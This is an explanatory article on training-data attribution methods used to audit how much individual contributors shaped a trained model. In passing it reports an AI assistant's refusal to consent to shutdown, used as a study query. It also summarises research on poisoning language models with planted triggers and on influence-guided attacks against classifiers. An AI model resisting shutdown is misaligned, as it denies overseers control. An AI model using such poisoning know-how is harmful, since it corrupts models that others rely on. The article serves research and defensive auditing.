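# Auditing how much individual contributors shaped a trained model

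## Measuring a contributor's influence

Training-data attribution is the study of how particular training records affect a model's behavior. Its methods estimate how a trained model would behave if some of its training data had been absent, or had counted for more or less. Engineers use these estimates to find mislabeled examples, select data and trace faults to their origin. A contributor is a person, organization or source that supplied a group of training records, such as a website, a circle of Wikipedia editors, a firm whose staff write example answers, or a single paid rater. An audit of contributors uses the same methods to estimate how much each group of records shaped the model, and whether someone who supplied only a few had an outsized effect.

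A model of this kind is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program gives the model one small batch of records after another and computes a loss for each record, which is high when the model predicts the record badly. The program then computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the loss fastest, and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. By the end of training, nearly every record has changed nearly every parameter, and each change started from the values that earlier changes had produced, so no part of the finished model comes from one contributor alone.

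Developers train language models in stages, using data from contributors at each one. They first pretrain a model on a huge body of general text, much of it from the web. They then fine-tune it by continuing to train it on a smaller set of records, such as example conversations. Many also build a reward model, a separate model that learns to score answers from human comparisons, and use its scores to train the main one.

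### Realized influence

What the auditor is after is a counterfactual. Take the model that the developer trained on all the data, and set beside it the model that the same procedure would have produced without the contributor's records. The contributor's realized influence is the difference in behavior between the two. Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *From Behavior to Provenance*, write it for any set of records $S$ as

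$$\tau_B(S) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\,B(\theta_{D,\xi}) - B(\theta_{D \setminus S,\,\xi})\,\right]$$

Here $\theta_{D,\xi}$ is the model trained on the full data $D$, and $\theta_{D \setminus S,\,\xi}$ is the model trained on $D$ without $S$. The behavior measure $B$ is a number representing the behavior under audit. The random seed $\xi$ determines details of a training run such as the order of the records, and $\mathbb{E}_{\xi}$ is an average over seeds, which is needed because two runs on identical data differ a little. Positive realized influence means that the records in $S$ raised $B$. The leave-one-out effect is the change in $B$ after removing one record, or one contributor, and retraining. For a contributor, it is realized influence with the sign reversed.

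Developers normally train one model on everyone's data, so nobody observes how it would have differed without a given contributor's. Bouadi and colleagues could observe this because they worked with a small model that makes predictions from tables, and with 5,000 artificial training tasks that they could withhold. They ranked the tasks by estimated influence, removed the top 5%, and retrained from scratch. The model's average score on 22 real datasets, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell by 0.013. Removing a random 5% lowered the score by 0.002, with a standard deviation of 0.004 over four draws. The top-ranked tasks therefore did have more influence than random ones. But the effect of removing all 250 of them was only about three times that standard deviation, and the effect of removing any single one would probably have been too small to detect.

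### Share, resemblance and provenance

Quantities that are easier to measure often stand in for realized influence. The easiest is the contributor's share of the data, which can overstate or understate that influence. A large contributor may have almost no realized influence if its records repeat what others also supply. If one encyclopedia out of ten is removed, for example, the model can learn the same facts from the other nine. A tiny contributor may have a great deal of influence. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 documents, 0.00016% of the training text, planted a hidden behavior in a model with 13 billion parameters.

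The main reason to audit after training is that a record's effect depends on all the other records and on the training run, so it isn't settled until the model exists. A developer can cap how much each contributor supplies, which stops anyone from flooding the dataset but doesn't limit the effect of what they supply. Reading the records beforehand helps find ones that look wrong, but it can't show how much a harmless-looking record will matter.

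Another substitute for measuring influence is to find the training records most similar to the model's output, a practice also called "attribution". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a system that ranks training documents by how similar the model's representations of them are to those of its own output, and explicitly states that it does not claim training influence. A result from Bouadi and colleagues supports this caution. When they retrained the model without 10% of their tasks, chosen by similarity, it got very slightly better, while removing random tasks made it slightly worse.

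Knowing an answer's provenance, meaning which document supports it, is useful but different from measuring a contributor's influence. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen et al., 2023) calls this corroborative attribution and distinguishes it from contributive attribution, which looks for the training sources that led the model to its output. A corroborating source need not have been in the training data.

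*DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) introduces FakeWiki, a benchmark for provenance methods made up of 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that do not exist. The researchers continued training nine language models on these articles and paraphrases of them, then asked the models questions that could be answered only from the articles. A provenance method had to use a model's reply to identify the right article. To make this hard, the researchers added "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic and much of its wording but drop or alter the facts required for the answer. On average, the best ordinary text search put a correct document in its top ten 37.3% of the time, and a ranker trained for the task did so 52.2% of the time.

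Even if the ranker correctly names an article that contains the fact, the leave-one-out effect of removing that article might be close to zero, because the paraphrases would remain. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier themselves warn against reading a high rank as a definitive causal claim.

A record can also influence a model's answer without supporting it. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched all 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of an 8-billion-parameter model's training text for the sources of simple facts. Word matching was better at finding passages that state the fact, but a gradient-based method was better at finding passages that influence the model's answer. One extra training step on a passage from the gradient-based method's top ten raised the probability of the right answer by 2.11%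 on average, compared with 0.83% for word matching. When asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa, but the top-ranked passage was about a California professor with the same first name. The model may have guessed the city from the name. The test is only a proxy for realized influence, because it measures the effect of training on a passage again rather than removing it. The gap between influence and factual support narrowed as models grew and trained for longer, but it was still present in the largest model.

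Which of these notions someone needs depends on their purpose. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) defines attribution broadly, as acknowledgment that a model used a work in some way, and leaves the details to negotiation between creators, users and companies. That may be enough for a novelist who wants credit, but an auditor who suspects that a contributor changed the model's behavior needs the counterfactual, meaning how the model would have behaved without that contribution.

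### Three choices behind the word "influence"

Even the counterfactual is not well defined until someone chooses the behavior measure, the intervention on the data, and the training process that produces the alternative model. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that attribution methods often disagree because they differ on these choices, and that people mistake the disagreement for estimation error. They tested this on a simple image classifier, small enough to compute the effects directly and so avoid estimation error. Changing one choice at a time often changed how the records ranked by influence.

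How well a method finds the records behind a behavior can depend on how that behavior is measured. Li, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on science questions with written explanations. About a tenth of the records were poisoned to teach the model to give a wrong answer when a trigger appeared in a certain kind of context. The attack worked on 80.9% of the prompts meant to set it off. The researchers then tried to find the poisoned records with TracIn, a method that compares gradients at several points in training. When they measured the behavior by the loss averaged over the whole response, the ranking scored 0.481, where 1 is perfect and chance is about 0.1. When they used the score of the answer token alone, it reached 0.872. Averaging probably diluted the signal, since the answer is one token and the explanation is many. Removing the top tenth of the records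 in the second ranking and retraining cut the attack's success rate to about 5%.

When the same researchers corrupted the explanations instead of the answers, the loss on the explanation worked better than the loss on the answer token, so the answer token isn't the right measure in general. Plain similarity had a worse fault than missing corrupted records. It flagged 21% of the decoys, which were records with the same trigger but correct answers, while random picking flagged 10%. In an audit, those decoys would be records from innocent contributors.

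An auditor can remove a training record, change its weight, or rewrite it. Removal suits a contributor who supplied whole documents. For a Wikipedia editor, it is fairer to restore the article's older wording than to remove the article, because the article would usually still exist without the editor.

Retraining a model without certain records requires a decision about how long to train. Bouadi and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed, so the remaining records filled the place of those removed. A shorter run would have been a different counterfactual. Another option is to replay the recorded run and leave a record out of the one step in which it was used. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that most estimates of that effect assume a simpler rule for updating parameters than the one developers now use. In one setting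 with GPT-2, a small language model, using the correct rule raised the estimates' rank correlation with the true replay effect from 0.37 to 0.73.

For pretraining, researchers who cannot repeat the original run sometimes substitute a small fine-tune. Claims about influence are most easily overstated here, because the fine-tune does not show how the original model would have differed without the contributor. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) studied the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a group of volunteers who had made 125 edits to Wikipedia pages. The researchers fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on 118 passages from the campaign and 118 unrelated Wikipedia passages, then estimated how removing each passage would change the loss on questions about animal welfare. In all five runs, the ten most influential passages came from the campaign. On general questions about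 the same companies and people, four to six of the top ten did, as expected by chance.

That is good evidence about the fine-tune, and the estimates agreed closely with actual removals. It is weak evidence about the models people use. Half of the fine-tuning data came from the campaign, which would be a speck in any pretraining corpus. The comparison passages had nothing to do with animals, so any text on animal welfare might have done as well, a gap that Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge. They also measured loss, not what a chatbot would tell anyone. (One of the three authors belongs to the campaign.)

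### The steps of an audit

With the choices made, an audit runs roughly as follows.

1. Choose a behavior and a measure for it, and fix both, along with the attribution method, before looking at any scores. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) points out that someone in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make.
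2. Score the records. Retraining once per record is out of the question for a large model, so the scores are estimates of the leave-one-out effect.
3. Combine the scores by contributor. This takes a reliable list of who supplied what, and *Traceprop* (2026), which reviews the common attribution packages, found none that connects its scores to such a list. Simple addition also ignores interactions between records, as *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes.
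4. Set a threshold above which a contributor deserves a closer look. Random groups of records of the same size give a natural yardstick.
5. Check by removal: take out the records of the contributors above the threshold, retrain, and compare the result with removing equally many records at random.

The last step, retraining the model without the high-scoring records, takes the most compute, so auditors may be tempted to skip it. Retraining sometimes confirms the scores. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports that the open model OLMo 2 7B began to comply with certain harmful requests after training on preference data, and that removing the records its method identified as responsible, then retraining, significantly reduced the behavior.

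Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, had less success with the later OLMo 3. They used several methods to score about 25,000 fine-tuning documents for seven behaviors, removed the top 10% and then the top 25%, and retrained the model. For most behaviors, this had no more effect than removing documents at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents pair "valid" with words like "feeling" or "concern", yet after the top 10% were removed, the model told users that their feelings were valid as often as before. It also still wrote in bold after bold type was removed from every document. Refusal of harmful requests was the only behavior that clearly changed with filtering.

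Bad scoring does not seem to be the whole explanation. On a test mixture of 6,000 documents of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless ones, removing the half that a second language model had judged worst cut the rate of misaligned answers from 18.7% to zero, while removing a random half cut it only to 13.9%. Rosser and Lee suspect that earlier training had already put most of the seven behaviors into the model, and that almost any fine-tuning brings them out; training on coding problems alone brought them out. Their fine-tune used only a 1% sample of the usual data, and a full run might behave differently. Still, if they are right, some behaviors have no responsible contributor in the data under audit. A ranking would still put some contributor first, and without the removal check that contributor would be blamed.

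## Influence functions

Most methods that score training records without retraining build on the influence function, a first-order (linear) estimate of the leave-one-out effect. The auditor uses calculus to find how the trained model would shift if a record's weight in training changed slightly, then extrapolates to removing the record entirely. The calculation needs only the finished model and its training data.

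### The derivation

Suppose that training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimize the average loss over $n$ records, $R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i, \theta)$. Now give one record $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The minimum moves to

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \left[\,R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta)\,\right]$$

Each record already has weight $1/n$, so setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ removes $z$ altogether. At a minimum the gradient is zero, which gives

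$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

The next step is to differentiate this equation with respect to $\epsilon$ and then set $\epsilon$ to zero. The first term changes because the parameters move, and the Hessian $H$ determines how fast. This is the matrix of second derivatives of $R$, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The second term leaves only the record's own gradient:

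$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z,\hat\theta) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

That is the effect on the parameters. To get the effect on a behavior measure $B$, apply the chain rule, which multiplies by the gradient of $B$, and then multiply by $-1/n$ for removal:

$$B(\hat\theta_{-z}) - B(\hat\theta) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla B(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

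The right-hand side is the query gradient times the inverse Hessian times the record gradient, where the query is the prompt and answer under audit. If $B$ is the loss on a correct answer, a positive value means that removing the record would raise the loss, so the record helped. Published scores often have the opposite sign. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) reports the effect of adding weight to a record, so a positive score there marks a harmful record. Anyone comparing scores from two software packages has to check each one's sign convention.

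Suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, and its training records are the numbers 2, 4, 4, 4 and 16. If the loss on a record $z$ is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$, the best $\theta$ is the average of the records, 6. The Hessian is 1, and the gradient for the record 16 is $6 - 16 = -10$. With $B = \theta$, the formula gives a predicted change of $-10/5 = -2$ when this record is removed. The true change is $-2.5$, from 6 to 3.5. The estimate is a fifth too small because removing one of five records is not a tiny change. With a thousand records, it would be a thousandth too small. In general, the shortfall grows with the record's leverage, which measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly the record determines its own fitted value.

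The record gradient is large when the model fits the record badly, so outliers tend to score high. The inverse Hessian reflects how tightly the other records constrain the parameters. One record can barely move the parameters where many others constrain them, because the loss curves steeply there, but the same gradient moves them much further where few do and the loss is nearly flat. A contributor with a handful of records on a rare subject can therefore matter more than one with thousands on a common subject.

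### From robust statistics to machine learning

Frank Hampel introduced influence functions in 1974 in robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad observations cannot ruin. Louis Jaeckel had published a closely related idea, the infinitesimal jackknife, two years earlier, and Dennis Cook and others soon developed similar diagnostics for regression. Their datasets were small enough that they could compute exact answers; one of Cook's examples had 24 records and 10 parameters.

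*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the method to modern machine learning. One of its experiments resembles an audit for outsized influence. Koh and Liang used records of 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, 3 of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not been, leaving four, and the resulting model misjudged many children in the test set. The model's coefficients did not show why, since 14 of the 127 patient features had a larger coefficient than the one marking a patient as a child. Influence scores did show the cause. For a randomly chosen misjudged child, the four children left in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients.

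An auditor may not know which behavior to examine. For this situation, Koh and Liang score each record by its influence on its own loss, which approximates how badly the model would predict the record if it had never trained on it. They flipped the spam or non-spam label on 10% of 4,147 emails, then simulated a person checking the emails in order of score. Checking in this order repaired the data faster than checking the emails with the highest loss first or checking at random.

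The same mathematics can help an attacker. Koh and Liang used it to choose imperceptible changes to a single training image that would make an image classifier mistake a particular dog for a fish, or a fish for a dog. Altering one of the 1,800 training images was enough to cause the mistake for 57% of the 591 test images they tried. However, they retrained only the classifier's last layer, which makes the problem about as simple as ordinary regression. They also expected attacks to get harder as the number of training records grows.

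### What the derivation assumes

The derivation requires that $\hat\theta$ be a true minimum and that the change in weight be small. It also requires a positive-definite Hessian, which means the loss curves upward in every direction, so that the minimum is unique and the inverse exists. Simple regressions usually meet these requirements, but neural networks usually don't, because many different parameter settings fit the data equally well and developers stop training before reaching a minimum. The loss may even curve downward in some directions.

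Koh and Liang tried the formula anyway on an image network that had not converged after 500,000 training steps. They used damping, which adds a constant to the curvature in every direction, and the predicted changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual changes. This is encouraging, but they measured the actual changes by removing a record and continuing to train from the finished parameters, rather than retraining from scratch. The network also had only 2,616 parameters.

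Most later work also replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian $G$, which treats the model's outputs as linear in the parameters and so has no negative curvature. With damping, $H$ becomes $G + \lambda I$, which is always invertible. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that the resulting formula no longer estimates the effect of retraining. It approximates the effect of adjusting the finished model to fit one record better or worse, with a penalty for moving its outputs and parameters far from where they were. The result can differ from realized influence, and they expect the estimates to miss any large reorganization that a record set off during training.

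Damping has another drawback that matters for small contributors. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) shows that damping multiplies each direction's part of the score by $h/(h+\lambda)$, where $h$ is the curvature in that direction. This keeps the score stable, because steep directions keep nearly all of their part while flat ones lose most of it. But a few unusual records can shift the model most easily in flat directions, so heavy damping could hide the contributor that an audit is looking for.

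Removing one record among millions is a safely small change, but removing all of a large contributor's data may not be. Koh and Liang left open how to estimate the effect of all the patients from one hospital.

### The two expenses

A model with a billion parameters has a gradient with a billion entries and a Hessian with $10^{18}$ entries. At four bytes each, the Hessian's entries would fill four million terabytes. Inverting it takes on the order of $10^{27}$ operations, or about 30,000 years on a processor doing $10^{15}$ operations a second.

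The influence calculation needs only the product of the inverse Hessian and the query gradient, $v = H^{-1}\nabla B$, not the inverse itself. An auditor can compute $v$ once for each query, then multiply it by the gradient of every record. Koh and Liang approximated $v$ without forming the Hessian, using an iterative method now usually called LiSSA. Each iteration takes about as much computation as a gradient, but large models can need thousands of iterations for each query.

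Computing the gradient for every record is also expensive. It takes roughly as much compute as training on all the data once, which Choe and colleagues say often costs more than $1 million when pretraining a large language model. Each shortcut below reduces one of the two expenses but has a drawback.

### Dropping curvature

The simplest shortcut replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, as if the loss curved equally in all directions. The score is then the dot product of two gradients, $\nabla B^\top \nabla L(z)$. This method is known as gradient similarity.

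TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues published in 2020, reaches a similar formula by following training as it happens. One training step on record $z$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla L(z)$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and so changes $B$ by about $-\eta\,\nabla B^\top\nabla L(z)$. TracIn adds up these products over several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

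$$\text{TracIn}(z) = \sum_k \eta_k\, \nabla B(\theta_k)^\top \nabla L(z,\theta_k)$$

If $B$ is a loss, a positive total means that training on $z$ tended to lower it. No minimum is required. But the sum treats each step's effect as permanent, although later steps can amplify or undo it. (More expensive "unrolling" methods follow the effect through the rest of training.)

Without curvature, the score also ignores how the other records constrain the model's parameters. Koh and Liang demonstrate the resulting error in a simple model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so neither is the dot product of two images. Gradient similarity therefore rates every training image of a 7 as helpful for recognizing a 7, and every image of a 1 as harmful. In fact, many of the harmful images were 7s that were so unlike the test image that they made the model less likely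 to call it a 7. Grosse and colleagues found that, in a language model with 810 million parameters, the passages ranked highest by gradient similarity had no noticeable relationship to the query.

Dropping curvature is not always so damaging. In the experiment by Li, Zhao and colleagues, TracIn did well at finding the poisoned science questions once the researchers had chosen a suitable behavior measure. Those questions shared a planted pattern, which probably made their gradients easy to pick out.

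### Factoring the curvature

K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, keeps an approximate Hessian in a form small enough to invert. James Martens and Roger Grosse developed it in 2015 to speed up training. It exploits the structure of a neural network's layers, most of which multiply a vector of inputs $a$ by a matrix of weights. For one token, the gradient of the loss with respect to those weights is simply $a$ combined with $s$, the gradient with respect to the layer's outputs. Every input is paired with every output, an operation written $a \otimes s$ and called a Kronecker product. The layer's block of the Gauss-Newton Hessian is the average of $aa^\top \otimes ss^\top$, and K-FAC approximates that average by taking the two averages separately:

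$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes S, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \quad S = \mathbb{E}[ss^\top]$$

The inverse of $A \otimes S$ is $A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1}$, so only the two smaller matrices need to be inverted. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full block has about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries, while $A$ and $S$ together have about 34 million.

K-FAC ignores all interactions between layers, and within a layer it assumes that the inputs are statistically independent of the output gradients. EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, partly corrects for the independence assumption. It takes the principal directions that $A$ and $S$ imply, then measures how much the gradients vary along each one instead of inferring it from the product. The correction needs another pass over the data and may not always be worth it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) saw no clear improvement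 in *Under the Influence* and used plain K-FAC.

EK-FAC's main advantage is that its factors need fitting only once per model and can be reused for every query, whereas LiSSA starts again each time. Grosse and colleagues found that the two methods estimated the repaired formula's target, the adjusted finished model, about equally accurately, and that EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster over several queries. Both were more accurate than gradient similarity.

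### Compressing the gradients

Even with the curvature factored, the gradients of individual records are too big to store. Compression makes them small enough to keep on disk, so they only have to be computed once. A new query then requires only computing its own gradient and searching the stored ones.

The usual way to compress a gradient is to multiply it by a random matrix that maps billions of entries to a few thousand, but this matrix can be impractically large. Choe and colleagues calculate that it would occupy 128 terabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters and about 4,000 compressed dimensions. Their method, LoGra, avoids this by using the same Kronecker structure as K-FAC. It compresses a layer's inputs and output gradients separately, then combines them, so it never forms the full gradient and its matrices take up about 1 gigabyte. On Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, with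 a dataset of a billion tokens, LoGra processed data up to 6,500 times as fast as EK-FAC.

Any part of a gradient outside the retained directions is lost. Choe and colleagues defend this by pointing out that damping already shrinks the flat directions, so keeping only the steepest ones discards little that the damped formula would have used. This is reasonable for their intended use, which is paying typical contributors fairly. For finding an unusual contributor, discarding the flat directions has the same weakness as damping, but more severely, because it removes them instead of shrinking them.

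TrackStar, the method Chang and colleagues used to search an entire pretraining corpus, combines several corrections. It processes the gradient of each record and query as follows.

1. Divide each entry by the typical size of the gradient for that parameter, which the training program has already estimated. This stops a few parameters with huge gradients from dominating.
2. Compress the result to 65,536 dimensions by random projection.
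3. Correct for curvature, using an approximation computed from the compressed gradients of both records and queries. Including the queries reduces the weight of whatever they all share, such as the wording of a question template.
4. Scale the result to length 1.

The influence score is the dot product of the two processed gradients. Scaling the gradients to length 1 improves the search, because otherwise the same few records with very large gradients would appear near the top for many queries. But the score then measures only how well the direction of a record's gradient matches the query's, not how far the record could move the model. If a contributor's records have an outsized effect because their gradients are unusually large, the score leaves out that size. Adding up these scores over a contributor's records also doesn't directly estimate the contributor's realized influence.

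### The first studies of large language models

Before 2023, no one had applied influence functions to a model with more than 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, used EK-FAC on four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. For each query, they scored 512-token passages from the pretraining data. They tried preselecting 10,000 passages that shared words with the query, but this would miss influential passages that didn't. For most of the work, they instead scanned at least 10 million unfiltered passages, about 5 billion tokens. To make this feasible, they compressed the query gradients so that hundreds fit in memory and they could process many queries in one pass over the data.

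Influence was uneven but widely spread. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. Grosse and colleagues plotted eight queries, and for each one the formula predicted that adding a second copy of any single passage would multiply the probability of the answer by at most about 2.7. Even a 10% increase was rare. Since the answers were long and otherwise improbable, they concluded that the model had learned to produce them from many passages together. For an audit, this suggests that scores for single records will often be too small to mean much, and that a contributor's total matters more.

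The kind of passage that had the most influence changed with model size. One query was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. In the smallest model, the most influential passages only shared words with it, such as "continue" and "existing"; one was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. In the largest model, the most influential passage was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's crew prepares to leave behind its lonely computer, Hal. Word order still mattered, since a passage had substantial influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer.

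An auditor would need to overcome the study's limits. It covered only the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the parameters, and only a fraction of the pretraining data. It also covered only pretraining, although many of the replies came from a larger assistant that had also been fine-tuned. The results therefore concern how a reply became possible and don't explain why the assistant gave it.

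A year later, Chang and colleagues scored every passage instead of a sample. For their main tests they used 5,415 facts, each phrased as a sentence for the model to complete. Besides the gap between influence and factual support, they found that a method can seem to work only because its test is too small. TRAK, an earlier gradient-based method, had performed well at picking the sentence that stated a fact from among about 300 others. Chang and colleagues reproduced this result, with a score of 0.401 on a scale where 1 means that a correct sentence always ranks first and 0.5 that it always ranks second. When they searched all 19.6 million sentences in the collection, the score fell to 0.001. They attribute most of the failure to TRAK's behavior measure and to the fact that it doesn't scale gradients to equal length. A method that finds a contributor among hundreds of sentences may therefore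 fail among millions, so an auditor should test it at the scale of the real data.

Sindlinger and colleagues studied how a high influence score relates to a record's content. They trained pairs of small language models, one on a full corpus and the other on the same corpus without any sentence that had a certain property, such as a particular grammatical construction. This let them pick out test sentences that only the full-corpus model got right. On average, the records that influence functions ranked highest were relevant to these sentences, but they did not always contain the construction or fact being tested. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a score is wrong just because a contributor's top records seem unconnected to the behavior.

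### Cost and scale in 2026

Free software now automates most of this work. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) describe a library from the research group EleutherAI that offers K-FAC, EK-FAC, TrackStar and unrolling methods. They generally advise using the method closest to full unrolling that the budget allows. Unrolling requires checkpoints from the training run, but the developers of open models such as Llama and Qwen publish only the final parameters. An outside auditor examining these models' pretraining therefore has to rely on influence functions, and also needs the training data.

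Bergson can also handle behaviors that have no obvious loss. For example, a person or another model can recognize flattery, but no single correct answer defines it. The auditor has the model answer a prompt several times, asks a second language model to rate how flattering each answer is, and uses the ratings to weight the gradients of the answers. The result is the query gradient. With this method, the auditor doesn't have to write an example of the behavior, but the influence scores depend on the second model's judgment.

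*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on size and speed. Its library runs EK-FAC with compressed gradients on a 110-billion-parameter model, using four Nvidia H200 processors. On the same hardware, EK-FAC in Bergson ran out of memory above 7 billion parameters, partly because Bergson keeps the curvature factors at full size. The dattri-LLM library scored 84 passages of 512 tokens per second on a 7-billion-parameter model and 5.6 per second on the 110-billion-parameter model. At those rates, a fine-tuning set of a billion tokens would take about six and a half hours on the smaller model and four days on the larger. A trillion tokens of pretraining text would take 11 years on the larger model with the same four processors, so a full audit of pretraining still requires a data center.

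Compression accounts for much of the speed, and Liu and colleagues measured how it affects accuracy. They trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 512 short passages, then replayed the training 50 times with a different passage left out each time. Full EK-FAC took 57 minutes to score the passages for 64 queries, and its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.40 with the true effects. The compressed version took two minutes and reached 0.30. On the much smaller GPT-2, the correlation was 0.70 with compression and 0.66 without it.

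All these methods compute a gradient for every new query, which is acceptable for an occasional audit but not for paying contributors each time someone uses a model. Ma and Nyarko (2025), in *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, propose doing the heavy computation in advance. They briefly train the finished model twice, once with a record weighted slightly up and once with it weighted slightly down, and save both sets of parameter changes. To score the record's influence on a query, they run the two altered models on the query and compare the outputs, without computing a gradient. Each item scored needs its own two sets of changes, each as large as the model, so the method would be more practical for a few dozen publishers than for millions of records. Ma and Nyarko have tested it only on records, in a network with 110,000 parameters.

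## Regressions on retrained subsets

Influence functions extrapolate from one finished model. A more direct approach is to train many models on different subsets of the data and see how their behavior varies. This works whether or not training reached a minimum, and the changes to the data can be large. The drawback is that every observation requires a training run.

### Datamodels

A datamodel is a regression that predicts a model's output from which records were in its training set. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, developed the method on image classifiers. For a single test image, the steps are:

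1. Draw a random subset of the training records, such as half of them.
2. Train a new model from scratch on that subset.
3. Record the new model's output on the test image. Ilyas and colleagues used the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any wrong class.
4. Repeat many times, then regress the outputs on the records' presence.

Let $y_i$ be the output of the $i$-th model, and let $z_{ij}$ be 1 if record $j$ was in its training subset and 0 if not. With $m$ models, the regression finds the coefficients $w$ that minimize

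$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(y_i - w_0 - \sum_j w_j z_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

The coefficient $w_j$ estimates how much the presence of record $j$ adds to the output, averaged over what else might be in the training set. If the subsets are random halves and the last term is left out, $w_j is essentially the average output of the models trained with the record minus the average output of those trained without it. The last term is a penalty that sets the coefficients of unimportant records to exactly zero, and a regression with this penalty is called a LASSO. A regression on 300,000 models without the penalty gave worse predictions than one on 10,000 models with a well-chosen penalty.

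The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 models, each on a random half of the training set. Training one model took 17 seconds on an Nvidia A100 processor, so a machine with eight A100s could train them all in about a week. They used the same models for every test image.

On new random halves of the training set, the predicted and actual margins had a correlation above 0.99. Removing chosen images from the full training set is a harder test and closer to an audit. When the researchers removed between 10 and 1,280 images, many of them picked for their high scores, the predicted and actual changes still had a correlation of 0.96. For a fifth of the test images they examined, removing fewer than 40 particular training images was enough to make retrained models get the answer wrong.

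Each training run has its own random seed, so a datamodel describes what the training procedure tends to produce. This fits the definition of realized influence, which is also an average over seeds, but a datamodel can't explain a quirk of the one model that a developer released.

An auditor may need far fewer than 300,000 models if only a few records matter. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) shows that when $k$ of $N$ records have any average effect, the LASSO's error with $M$ models is at most proportional to $\sqrt{k \log(N)/M}$. Doubling the dataset therefore barely raises the number of models needed, while doubling the number of influential records doubles it.

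### TRAK and the linear datamodeling score

Datamodels also suggest a test for cheaper methods, which is whether their scores predict the outputs of models retrained on random subsets. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, made this into the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. For each random subset, they add up the scores of the records in it to get a predicted output, then train models on the subset to get the actual output. The LDS is the rank correlation $\rho$ between the two lists:

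$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\{y_i\},\ \Big\{\sum_j \tau_j z_{ij}\Big\}\Big)$$

Here $\tau_j$ is the method's score for record $j$. The usual figure is an average over many test examples. A value of 1 means that the method put the subsets in the right order, and 0 means that its order was unrelated to the true one. Because only the order counts, a method that made every effect twice too large would get the same LDS. (Some work on unrolling methods, such as that of Deng and colleagues, reports correlations with leave-one-out effects instead, which are not comparable.)

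TRAK itself estimates the scores from a handful of models. It treats the model's output as a linear function of the parameters near their final values, which turns training into something like logistic regression, with each record's gradient as its input. It compresses the gradients by random projection and applies a known leave-one-out formula for logistic regression:

$$\tau_j = \phi(x)^\top (\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_j\,(1 - p_j)$$

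In this formula, $\phi(x)$ and $\phi_j$ are the compressed gradients of the query and the record, $\Phi$ stacks the gradients of all records, and $p_j$ is the probability the model assigns to the record's correct answer. The formula has the same structure as an influence function, with $\Phi^\top\Phi$ in place of the Hessian. TRAK then averages the results over several models trained on random subsets and, for some tasks, sets the smallest scores to zero.

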